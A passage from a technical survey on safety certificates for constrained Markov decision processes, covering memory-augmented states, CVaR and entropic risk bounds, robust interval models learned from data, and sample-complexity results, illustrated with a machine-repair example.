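Mutti and colleagues optimize exactly for single runs by replacing each state with the whole history so far and giving F as a reward at the end. This makes the problem linear again, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. For functions of D, the visit counts so far and the current state would suffice, because the order of visits does not matter. Six steps in three states can produce 729 sequences but only 28 sets of counts. With many states, even the number of possible sets of counts becomes unmanageable.

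### Adding memory to the state

Many safety requirements need much less memory than that. To limit the chance that the machine ever needs a repair, we can record in the state whether it has already had one. If we assign a cost of 1 to the first repair and 0 to later ones, the expected cost equals the chance of at least one repair (again treating discounting as a chance of stopping). The number of states doubles from two to four, and every certificate for expected costs applies to the enlarged model. The extracted policy may use the added information, for instance by slowing down after the first repair.

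If what happens after a failure doesn't matter, changing the transitions is simpler. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) changes them so that a run that enters an unsafe state never leaves it. Each step earns 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. A run that stays safe forever therefore has a long-run average of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average reward equals the probability of staying safe forever. A linear program finds the highest possible probability from every starting state.

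If a machine keeps running fast with any fixed positive probability, its chance of never breaking is zero. In a finite model, a run can stay safe forever only by reaching a region where some policy avoids failure with certainty.

Omidi and colleagues tested the method on a moving mass and an inverted pendulum, dividing their positions and speeds into grids of 25,921 and 40,401 states. Lowering the required probability of safety from 1 toward 0.4 nearly doubled the set of acceptable starting states for the pendulum but made little difference for the moving mass. They estimated the transition probabilities from 100 simulations per state-action pair. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 simulations, so a state that is certain to be safe in the grid model may not be safe in the original system.

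For requirements in temporal logic, the memory is a finite automaton, as in the certificates of Baier and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses the same construction to maximize the probability of one property while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. In one example, a safe action reaches the target half the time, and a more effective but riskier action enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the process must avoid unsafe states with probability at least 0.9, the best policy chooses the riskier action a quarter of the time.

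Wagner and colleagues prove that choosing randomly between two memoryless policies at the start is always enough for an optimal solution, and that a single memoryless policy may not be. The optimal solution can therefore commit some deployments permanently to a less safe policy, as the choice between "always fast" and "always slow" does. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, a single memoryless policy on the enlarged model is enough.

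They also give an algorithm that learns the model from experience and converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but no such method can guarantee a good policy after a known number of steps. One reason is that a finite sample may not distinguish a loop with no escape from one with a one-in-a-billion chance of escape, even though the two behave very differently in the long run.

To enforce a budget within each run, the state must include the cost so far. For a cap of two repairs, three values are enough (zero, one or two repairs so far). Costs that take many values, or budgets for several resources at once, can multiply the number of states by thousands. Tail-risk measures, which average the cost of the worst runs, also depend on how cost is distributed across runs.

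### A limit after every history

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement. Each state s has a limit θ(s), and after any history the policy could produce, the expected discounted cost from then on must not exceed the limit for the current state. Low costs earlier in a run, or in other runs, therefore cannot offset a high expected cost from that point on.

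Suppose the machine's expected future cost must be at most 0.9 whenever it is working and 1.81 whenever it is broken. The memoryless policy that runs fast with probability 20/91 meets both limits, as its supersolution proves. Choosing "always fast" or "always slow" at random at the start violates the first limit. After a single fast step, the policy must be "always fast", so the expected future cost on returning to "working" is 3.10, which exceeds 0.9. This constraint therefore distinguishes two policies that have the same occupancy measure.

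Optimal policies may now need memory. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. The cost limit is 0 at s₁ and 1 at the other two states. A memoryless policy must never take the rewarding action, because the process might have started in s₁. A policy that remembers the starting state can take it after s₂ and earns γ/2 in expectation.

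Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Gan and Mandal compute, for each state, the set of pairs of expected reward and cost that some acceptable policy can achieve. They start with a box that contains every possible pair, then repeatedly discard pairs that exceed the state's limit or that no action can produce from the pairs remaining at the next states. To act, the policy stores one target pair, finds action probabilities that achieve it, and passes a new target to the next state. For a fixed discount factor, the method takes polynomial time to come within ε of the best reward while exceeding each limit by at most δ.

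The final sets could also serve as a certificate, although Gan and Mandal do not present them as one. For each corner of a set, a solver would supply the action probabilities and the next targets, and a checker would confirm that they reproduce the corner within the allowed error. Size is again the obstacle, because the sets lie on a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with the number of costs. The published demonstration has only four states, five actions and one cost.

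## Can limits on risk be put in the same form?

Even a limit that applies after every history is a limit on an average, so a policy can meet it and still have rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 1 in every run, while another has a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1. But over the worst 5% of runs, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 20, because a fifth of those runs have a cost of 100.

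The average cost of the worst fraction α of runs is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α. An older measure, value-at-risk, is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of runs exceed. At α = 5%, value-at-risk is 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so it ranks the dangerous policy as the safer one. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, prefers CVaR because value-at-risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are.

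Treating discounting as a chance of stopping leaves every expected cost unchanged but changes the risk, as Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) point out in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*. A cost of 0.2 at every step, discounted by 0.9, always adds up to 2. If each run instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the undiscounted total still averages 2, but its CVaR at 5% is about 7.7. From here on, the machine's runs end at random in this way, and the cost C of a run is its number of repairs.

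| Policy | Expected repairs | Average in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| fast with probability 20/91 at each working step | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| one choice at the start, "always fast" or "always slow" | 0.90 | 8.9 |
| fast until the first repair, slow afterwards | 0.82 | 1 |

The first two policies have the same visit counts, so no condition on the original occupancy measure can express a limit on CVaR.

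### A linear program for each threshold

In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that turns CVaR into a minimization over a threshold η:

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(0, C − η)] }.

For the policy that sometimes costs 100, the formula with η = 0 gives 0 + 20 × 1 = 20, the exact value. With η = 10, the average excess over the threshold is 0.9, and the formula gives 10 + 20 × 0.9 = 28. The η that minimizes the formula is the value-at-risk.

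The excess over η depends on the total cost of a run, so we add the cost so far, w, to the state. An action with cost c then raises the excess by

max(0, w + c − η) − max(0, w − η).

For a fixed η, this is an ordinary cost on the enlarged state. The limit CVaR ≤ d becomes an upper limit of α(d − η) on the expected total of that cost, and the problem is again a linear program over visit counts. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of risk-averse control, lists linear programming among the methods that use such enlarged states.

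Suppose the operator keeps the limit of 0.9 on expected repairs and also wants the worst 5% of runs to average at most 2 repairs. Repairs come in whole numbers, so only η = 0, 1 and 2 need to be tried. The best rewards are 10.12 for η = 0, 11.06 for η = 1 and 11.1 for η = 2. The best reward without the CVaR limit is also 11.1, so adding the limit doesn't lower it. One optimal policy runs fast until the first repair, then runs fast with probability 1/36 at each working step until the second, and always runs slowly after that.

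### Any threshold gives a sound bound

Because CVaR is the minimum over η, every η gives an upper bound on it. A certificate therefore consists of any η and a supersolution u for the excess cost on the enlarged state. It proves that

CVaR ≤ η + u(start)/α.

A checker does not need to know whether η is the best choice, since a poor η only loosens the bound.

For the policy that runs fast with probability 20/91, η = 3 and these eight numbers form a valid certificate:

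| Repairs so far | u(working) | u(broken) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.1629 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.3627 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.81 |
| 3 or more | 0.9 | 1.81 |

The last row is the machine's original certificate, because every repair after the third counts in full. In the row above it, repairing a broken machine adds no excess and leads back to "working" with probability 0.9, so u(broken) must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The certificate proves that the CVaR is at most 3 + 20 × 0.081 = 4.62, and the true value is 4.61.

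Other thresholds give looser bounds for the same policy, even with exact values of u:

| η | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on CVaR | 18.0 | 9.06 | 5.60 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 5.32 |

The bound for η = 0 is the expected cost divided by α, so an ordinary certificate for expected cost also bounds the tail risk.

To prove that no policy meets a CVaR limit, however, one must rule out every threshold that could work. If costs are nonnegative whole numbers and d is a whole number, it is enough to check the whole-number thresholds from 0 to d, which takes d + 1 Farkas certificates. A proof that a policy is close to optimal also needs an upper bound on reward for each of these thresholds.

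### How fast the state grows

Once the cost so far has reached η, its exact value no longer matters. Meggendorfer uses the same fact for processes that run until they reach a goal, where an optimal policy only has to minimize the expected remaining cost once the cost so far passes the value-at-risk. With whole-number costs, the enlarged model therefore needs only η + 1 cost levels. A model with 100,000 states and a threshold of 99 grows to ten million states, the size above which Storm usually ran out of time. Tracking two such costs separately would require a billion states.

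Mean and variance depend on the whole distribution, so the high levels cannot be merged. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) consider a problem with |S| original states, T steps and whole-number rewards between −K and K, and bound the number of enlarged states by |S|(2KT + 1). With 1,000 states, 100 steps and K = 10, the bound is about two million. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with T. Discounting causes the same problem, because a repair adds a different amount at step 3 than at step 4.

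Rounding every cost up to a multiple of some δ limits the number of levels. Higher costs cannot lower CVaR, so a certificate for the rounded costs is valid for the real ones. Over T steps, rounding raises the bound by at most Tδ.

Even with whole-number costs, the threshold can be very large. Suppose a robot must pass ten checkpoints in a row, passes each with probability 0.1, and returns to the start whenever it fails. If each attempt costs 1, the expected total is about 11 billion. Meggendorfer gives a linear program and a form of value iteration that find the exact optimal CVaR for such problems, but both take exponential time in the worst case. Optimal policies can also require exponential memory.

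### A smaller state that gave wrong answers

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, replaced the cost so far with a risk level between 0 and 1. Many later papers adopted the method, since a bounded number is easier to divide into a grid than a total that may grow without limit. The method rests on a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. In this formula, an adversary shifts probability toward bad next states but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α, where α is the current risk level. The current CVaR is the worst weighted average of the CVaRs at the next states that the adversary can produce, with each next state's risk level depending on how much the adversary shifted its probability.

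The error came from choosing the best action separately for each risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with α = 0.5, where outcomes are rewards and a higher CVaR is therefore better. The process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The second state gives a reward of 10.

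With the safe action, the worst half of runs pays 0. With the gamble, the worst half averages −14, because it includes the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

Suppose the adversary puts weight z on the first state. The safe action then gives 10 − 10z, and the gamble gives the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50. The method lets the policy pick the better action after seeing z, so the adversary's best choice is z = 0.6, where both actions give 4. A real policy has to commit to an action before the adversary chooses z, so the method has swapped a maximum and a minimum. The resulting error always makes the policy look safer than it is, and a finer grid of risk levels does not help.

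In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the failure to policy evaluation. When a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the method's value can exceed the policy's true CVaR, because the risk levels the method assigns along different histories may be inconsistent. They also construct a model in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level. These results do not contradict the original formula, which covers policies whose actions do not depend on the adversary's choices. Hau and colleagues note that methods based on the running total do not have this flaw, so the certificates above are unaffected.

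### Risk measured step by step

Nested risk measures need no extra state variable. They apply a measure such as CVaR at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk already computed for the next state. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that such measures are time-consistent, meaning that plans made today do not conflict with the same measure applied later. The optimal policies depend only on the current state, and value iteration finds them.

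However, the nested measure can be far from the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.05. At the 5% level, the nested measure is 10 because it adds up the worst case at every step, but the CVaR of the total is only 2.25.

The nested value is also not always an upper bound on the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a coin toss sends half of all runs to a state that costs 1, and the other half to a state that costs 100 with probability 0.004 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.5, the second state has a CVaR of 0.8, so the first state is the worse of the two and the nested measure equals 1. But the worst half of all runs consists of the 0.2% that cost 100 and another 49.8% that cost 1, so the CVaR of the total cost is about 1.4. A valid supersolution for a nested measure can therefore fail to prove a limit on CVaR.

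In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (October 2025), Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues apply optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, to the cost of a single step chosen at random according to the normalized occupancy measure. Each measure in the family uses a threshold like η. For a fixed η, a limit on this risk is linear in the original visit counts, so the state does not have to be enlarged.

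Such a limit suits a quantity like speed, where the danger depends on a single moment. It cannot distinguish between policies with the same visit counts, such as the first two in the table of machine policies.

Their duality theorem holds for each fixed η if some policy meets the constraints with slack (Slater's condition). To include the search over η, they assume that Slater's condition holds throughout a convex set of thresholds around the best one. They leave open whether strong duality holds without this assumption. Verifying a policy does not depend on the answer, because any η gives a sound bound. In a finite, known model, strong duality for each fixed η also follows from linear programming, provided some policy meets the constraints.

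Lee and colleagues also trained neural network policies on four simulated navigation tasks. The last ten evaluation episodes of each task had no violations, though ten episodes are weak evidence about rare events. With constraints, the reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58 on one task and rose from 0.93 to 2.42 on another.

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of a cost C is

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)],

where β > 0 sets how heavily large costs count. It is close to the expected cost when β is small and approaches the worst case as β grows. The exponential turns a sum of costs into a product. Past costs therefore multiply every possible future by the same factor and do not affect which action is best. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, cite proofs that no other nonlinear risk measure of the total allows this kind of step-by-step calculation.

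Because β is hard to interpret, entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces it with a level α:

EVaR(C) = the lowest value over β > 0 of (1/β) log( E[exp(βC)] / α ).

For costs, EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level, so an upper bound on EVaR is also an upper bound on CVaR. As with η, any β gives a sound bound, and a poor choice of β only makes the bound looser.

To certify the expectation for a given policy, we need a nonnegative number W(s) for each state. If an action in s costs c, the inequality is

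W(s) ≥ exp(βc) × [ (probability that the run ends) + Σ (probability of continuing to s′) × W(s′) ],

averaged over the policy's actions. Repeated substitution shows that W(s) is at least E[exp(βC)] from s. The enlarged state is not needed.

For the machine's policy with probability 20/91, let exp(β) = 1.8, W(working) = 3.05 and W(broken) = 5.121. The right-hand sides are 3.0498 and 5.121, neither of which exceeds the corresponding W, so the certificate is valid. Since 3.05/0.05 = 61 is less than 1.8⁷ ≈ 61.2, EVaR is at most 7. The best β gives about 6.8, compared with a CVaR of 4.6. On the same two states, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with η = 0 gives a bound of only 18.

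Su and colleagues warn that the coefficients may be irrational, which would be a problem for an exact checker. If the costs are whole numbers, choosing a fraction for exp(β), as here, avoids this. Chernoff's inequality lets the same certificate bound the probability of many repairs. The chance of ten or more repairs is at most 3.05/1.8¹⁰, or 0.9%, although the true chance is about 0.04%.

EVaR can be much looser when a rare cost is very large. For the policy that costs 100 in one run out of a hundred, EVaR at 5% is about 77, almost four times the CVaR.

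To find the policy with the lowest entropic risk, Su and colleagues use a linear program with one unknown, W(s), per state. Stated in terms of costs, the program maximizes the sum of W(s) subject to the inequality above, reversed and imposed on every action. They require that every policy eventually ends the process. The expectation must also be finite, so the matrix of continuation probabilities, each multiplied by exp(βc), must have its largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, below 1. After each repair under the certified policy, another follows with probability 0.448, so exp(β) must be below 1/0.448, or 2.23. Under "always fast", exp(β) must be below 1.36.

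Solving this program for a finite list of β values gives a policy within any chosen distance of the best EVaR. Su and colleagues prove that some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. They illustrate this with a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and may stop at any time. At α = 0.2 the gambler never bets, and at α = 0.9 they make large bets and sometimes lose everything. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Marthe and colleagues show that the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β, and they find these values directly instead of using a grid.

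This program minimizes risk alone. Maximizing expected reward under a limit on entropic risk is harder. Reward depends on ordinary visit counts and risk depends on exponentially weighted ones, and both sets of counts must come from the same policy. Adding the cost so far to the state makes both reward and risk linear in one set of counts, but it enlarges the state space again. EVaR therefore saves more work in checking a policy than in finding the best one under a limit.

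### Variance

Variance counts unusually good results as risk too. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. A policy can reach zero variance by choosing 1 if the first reward was 0 and choosing 0 if it was 1, so that the total is always 1.

Deciding whether any policy has zero variance in its total reward is NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. With probability 1/2, the process ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, it passes through one state per number, where the policy adds or subtracts that number. The variance is zero only if the total is also 0 in the second case, which is possible for 3, 5 and 8 because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0.

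On the enlarged state, the mean and the expected square of the total reward are both linear in the visit counts. The variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean, so the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. Mannor and Tsitsiklis approximate the answer by solving a series of linear programs, each for a narrow range of means, in time polynomial in the size of the rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says the problem still lacks an efficient method.

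Certifying the variance of a given policy is easier. For any number m, the variance is at most E[(C − m)²], with equality when m is the mean of C. This bound is an expected cost on the enlarged state, so m can serve the same purpose as η.

### Limits on the chance of failure

A joint chance constraint requires a run to stay safe at every step with at least a given probability. It can be expressed with one extra yes-or-no variable. But the usual formulation minimizes the expected cost of all runs, so the best policy may fail on purpose if failed runs have a low cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, June 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that must succeed 60% of the time. The robot sometimes stays near its starting point to save energy, and otherwise takes a long, safe route.

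Schmid and colleagues propose an alternative that ignores the cost of failed runs. It adds the cost so far to the state, along with a final decision about whether the run counts. A run that does not count adds nothing to the objective or to the required probability of safety. The optimal policy also leaves out safe runs above a certain cost, because counting them would reward the policy for turning expensive runs into failures. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a constrained Markov decision process on the enlarged state.

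They tested both formulations in four simulated environments with a required success rate of 60%. The figures are average costs over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Environment | Usual, successful runs | Usual, failed runs | New, successful runs | New, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 16.38 | 0.96 | 16.23 | 6.85 |
| simple with a slit | 16.23 | 0.68 | 14.31 | 6.75 |
| zigzag | 13.30 | 0.72 | 12.63 | 6.83 |
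| balls | 9.21 | 0.73 | 7.04 | 4.10 |

Under the usual formulation, the robot barely moved in failed runs, so they incurred almost no cost. Under the new one, the robot failed while taking risky shortcuts, and its successful runs had lower cost.

The robot's position is represented by 2,500 grid cells, and tracking 225 cost levels raises the number of states to 562,500. Solving the problem for one value of the multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds. Schmid and colleagues also bound how much safety the policy can lose when it is applied to the original continuous system. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell width, but it assumes exact transition probabilities between cells, whereas the experiments estimated them from 500 simulated moves per action. Because the policy's actions depend on the cost so far, a certificate for its safety would also need a number for each of the 562,500 states,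 even though the safety requirement does not involve cost.

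## What remains of a certificate when the model is learned from data?

Every certificate so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but in practice they are usually estimated by counting outcomes. A small error in one probability can push the true cost over the limit, so the remedy is to certify the policy for every model in a set that very probably contains the true one.

### From counts to a confidence set

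Suppose the operator does not know how often the fast setting breaks the machine. In 740 trials of "fast", the machine breaks 370 times, so the estimated probability of a break is 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent trials differs from the true probability by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). For t = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at n = 738. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

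The 95% means that if many operators ran the same test, at most one in twenty would get an interval that misses the true value. The inequality assumes that the trials are independent, that the machine does not wear out during the test, and that the operator fixed the number of trials in advance. An operator who keeps testing until the result looks good needs a wider interval.

A larger model needs many intervals that all hold at once. For a million transition probabilities at an overall confidence of 95%, each state-action pair needs about 3,500 trials instead of 738, or about a billion trials for 300,000 pairs. Problems too large for counting need other tools, such as neural networks trained on a fixed dataset or conformal methods for continuous systems.

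Rare outcomes allow narrower intervals. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses an empirical Bernstein bound, whose half-width is √(4p(1−p)L/n) + 14L/(3n) for an observed frequency p. L grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals. With L = 10, p = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the half-width is 0.0025, compared with 0.0071 from Hoeffding's inequality. For p = 0.5, Hoeffding's interval is narrower.

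An outcome that never occurs in the data may still be possible. If the operator also tests the slow setting 740 times and it never breaks the machine, its true chance of doing so could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The example below assumes the operator knows from the machine's design that the slow setting is harmless.

### Two linear programs that look alike

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the flow constraints contain products of two unknowns, P(s′|s,a) and x(s,a). Efroni and colleagues make them linear again by treating each product as a single unknown:

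z(s,a,s′) = P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

This is the expected number of times that the process takes action a in state s and then moves to s′. If the probability lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound h, then

l × x(s,a) ≤ z(s,a,s′) ≤ h × x(s,a), where x(s,a) is the sum of z(s,a,s′) over s′.

The optimistic program maximizes reward subject to these constraints, along with the flow constraints and the cost limit. Its solution contains a policy and the model in the set that allows the most reward. For the machine, that model has a break probability of 0.45. The policy runs fast with probability 0.244 at each working step, and under that model its cost is exactly 0.9 and its reward is 11.32. If the break probability is really 0.5, the same policy has a cost of 0.99. The solution guarantees only that the policy meets the cost limit under some model in the set.

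The worst-case program takes a fixed policy π, adds the constraint that x(s,a) equals π(a|s) times the total visits to s, removes the cost limit, and maximizes the cost. Its optimal value is the policy's highest expected cost across all models in the set. If that value is at most d, the policy meets its limit with 95% confidence.

| Policy based on | Chance of "fast" | Cost if break probability is 0.45 | Cost if 0.5 | Cost if 0.55 | Reward if 0.5 |
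|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the optimistic program | 0.244 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 11.21 |
| the estimate | 0.220 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 11.10 |
| the worst case | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 11.01 |

The earlier optimal policy fails the worst-case test because its cost could be as high as 0.98. Lowering the chance of "fast" from 0.220 to 0.200 (exactly 200/1001) restores the guarantee and reduces the reward by about 0.09. With a hundred times as many trials, the interval would be a tenth as wide and the reward would fall by about 0.01.

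If the operator had only the 740 uneventful trials as evidence about the slow setting, even this policy could have a cost of 0.92. The probability of choosing "fast" would have to fall to about 0.194. Since either interval might be wrong, the overall confidence would be 90%.

The certificate for the worst case is a supersolution whose inequality holds for every model in the set:

u(s) ≥ Σ π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ max Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) ],

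where the outer sum runs over actions and the maximum over the permitted probabilities. For the machine's new policy, the old numbers u(working) = 0.9 and u(broken) = 1.81 pass, because 200/1001 × 0.55 is again 10/91. The proof applies the inequality one step at a time, so the bound also holds if the break probability drifts within the interval during use.

When the probabilities are bounded by intervals, we can find the maximum by sorting the next states by u. Suppose an action has three possible next states, with u equal to 5, 1 and 0 and with probabilities in [0.05, 0.15], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.5, 0.8]. The lower bounds add up to 0.65. We assign the remaining 0.35 in decreasing order of u, up to each upper bound, so the first state gets another 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.05. The maximum expected value is therefore 0.15 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.05.

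The dual of the optimistic program is also useful for verification. Its value of 11.32 is an upper bound on what any permitted policy can earn in any model in the set. The worst-case policy earns at least 10.92 in every model in the set, so with 95% confidence it is within 0.40 of the best permitted policy in the true model. If the optimistic program has no solution, a Farkas certificate proves that no policy meets the limit in any of the models.

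### Why uncertainty should be independent across states

An interval Markov decision process is a model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. Model checkers already handle such models. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM users can write an interval such as [0.85, 0.95] in place of a probability. PRISM then computes worst-case results by robust value iteration, which updates each state's value using the worst probabilities in its intervals. Storm also supports robust value iteration, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

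These methods depend on rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in every other state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the subject, explains why this matters. The worst case is the model an adversary would choose from the set after seeing the policy. If the set is rectangular and compact, the adversary also faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the same states, in which an action is a choice of transition probabilities. Value iteration therefore finds the worst case, and its error shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. Interval sets are rectangular, as are many other sets that limit the distance from the estimate separately in each state.

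Without rectangularity, even the cost of a fixed policy can be hard to bound. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route along given roads can visit every place exactly once and return to its start. Suppose a courier starts at a depot and earns 1 on each visit there. The uncertainty set contains every way of moving at random along the roads in which the probabilities of leaving each place add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of arriving there. The condition on arrivals links the states. It also keeps the average time between visits to the depot from exceeding n, the number of places, so the discounted reward is at least 1/(1−γⁿ). The adversary can reduce the reward to this value only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. For ten places and γ = 0.9, deciding whether the worst case is as low as 1.535 therefore decides whether such a route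 exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

The difficulty makes the linear programs above nonlinear. If the same unknown probability governs two states, the ratio z(s,a,s′)/x(s,a) must be equal in both, and no linear constraint on z can express this equality.

One can always enlarge a set to make it rectangular, which keeps the bound sound but may loosen it. Suppose a robot passes through two doors. A draft jams the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected number of jams is 1 for every p. Making the set rectangular lets the two probabilities vary separately, which raises the worst case to 1.2. The robot would then fail a test with a limit of 1.1, even though it meets that limit.

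Requirements on infinite runs are more sensitive to the intervals. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show that verifying them reduces to the ordinary case if the model is stable, meaning that every transition either is impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Counts alone rarely give such a model, because an outcome that never occurred still has an upper bound above zero. Someone has to use knowledge of the system to rule these transitions out, as the operator did for the slow setting.

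### Constraints in the worst case

The goal in a robust constrained Markov decision process is to maximize worst-case reward while keeping worst-case cost within the limit. This is easy in the machine example because a break probability of 0.55 is the worst value for both reward and cost, so we can solve the original linear program with 0.55 in place of 0.5.

The worst model for reward can also differ from the worst model for cost. If a warranty paid the operator 3 for each repair, frequent breakdowns would raise both the reward and the cost. The worst break probability would then be 0.45 for reward and still 0.55 for cost. Finding the worst case of a single objective r − λc would apply one model to both, which can understate the danger. Grand-Clément's theorem shows that some best policy ignores the past for convex rectangular sets, but it concerns a single objective and so does not settle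 this problem.

Verifying a given policy remains simple, since the checker can test one certificate for cost and another for reward. Any single model in the set also gives an upper bound on the reward a policy can guarantee, because a policy that meets the limit in every model meets it in that one, where the ordinary dual program bounds its reward. In the model with a break probability of 0.55 and no warranty, this bound is 10.92. The operator's worst-case policy guarantees exactly that much, so no other policy has a better guarantee.

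An ordinary linear program with rational data has a rational solution, which an exact checker can read, but a robust problem with rational data may not. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and no cost limits, in which the best memoryless policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1. The operator has to round such a policy and certify the rounded version, which will be slightly worse than optimal.

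### How many samples a feasible policy takes

The number of samples depends on whether the learned policy may exceed its limit slightly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may violate the limit by up to ε, and under strict feasibility it may not violate it at all. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the best. For S states and A actions, with immediate rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the required numbers of samples grow as

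- relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)
- strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ε² ζ²),

apart from constants and logarithms. Here ζ is the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limit. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in either case. The relaxed problem is as easy as learning without constraints.

The gap between the two bounds comes from the multiplier λ. To be safe in the true model, the learner tightens the limit by Δ and solves the estimated problem. This lowers the reward by about λΔ, and λ can be as large as 1/((1−γ)ζ). Keeping the loss below ε then requires a Δ of about (1−γ)ζε, and the estimated costs must be accurate to within Δ. The number of samples grows as the inverse square of the allowed error, so solving the strict problem takes 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as many. In the machine example, γ = 0.9, and "always slow" never breaks the machine,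 so ζ equals the limit, 0.9. The factor is then about 120. With a limit of 0.09, it would be about 12,000.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) applies the same idea to long-run averages and tightens the limit by εζ/32. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bai, Bedi and colleagues use a tightened limit for convex constraints, without building a model first. Their algorithm's visit counts satisfy the flow constraints only approximately, so they have to prove separately that the extracted policy respects the limits.

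A real robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state, so it has to learn from whole episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm for this setting. With episodes of H steps, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. These bounds have the same form as the simulator bounds, with H in place of 1/(1−γ). The strict guarantee covers only the returned policy, so policies used during learning may exceed the limit.

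These bounds are for the hardest problems of a given size. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) obtains a bound that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² by repeatedly solving the linear program over visit counts as samples arrive. The program has finitely many corners, and once the learner has identified the best one, it only has to solve a set of linear equations. The bound is larger when another corner is almost as good, and it allows the cost limits to be violated by up to ε. It also grows much faster with the number of states. Without cost limits, it is proportional to S⁴/((1−γ)⁴Δε), where Δ now stands for the gap between the best corner and the next. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, this is smaller than the usual worst-case bound only if ε is below about one in ten million, even before counting logarithmic factors. The result matters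 in theory but gives little practical help for models of moderate size.

### Violations while learning

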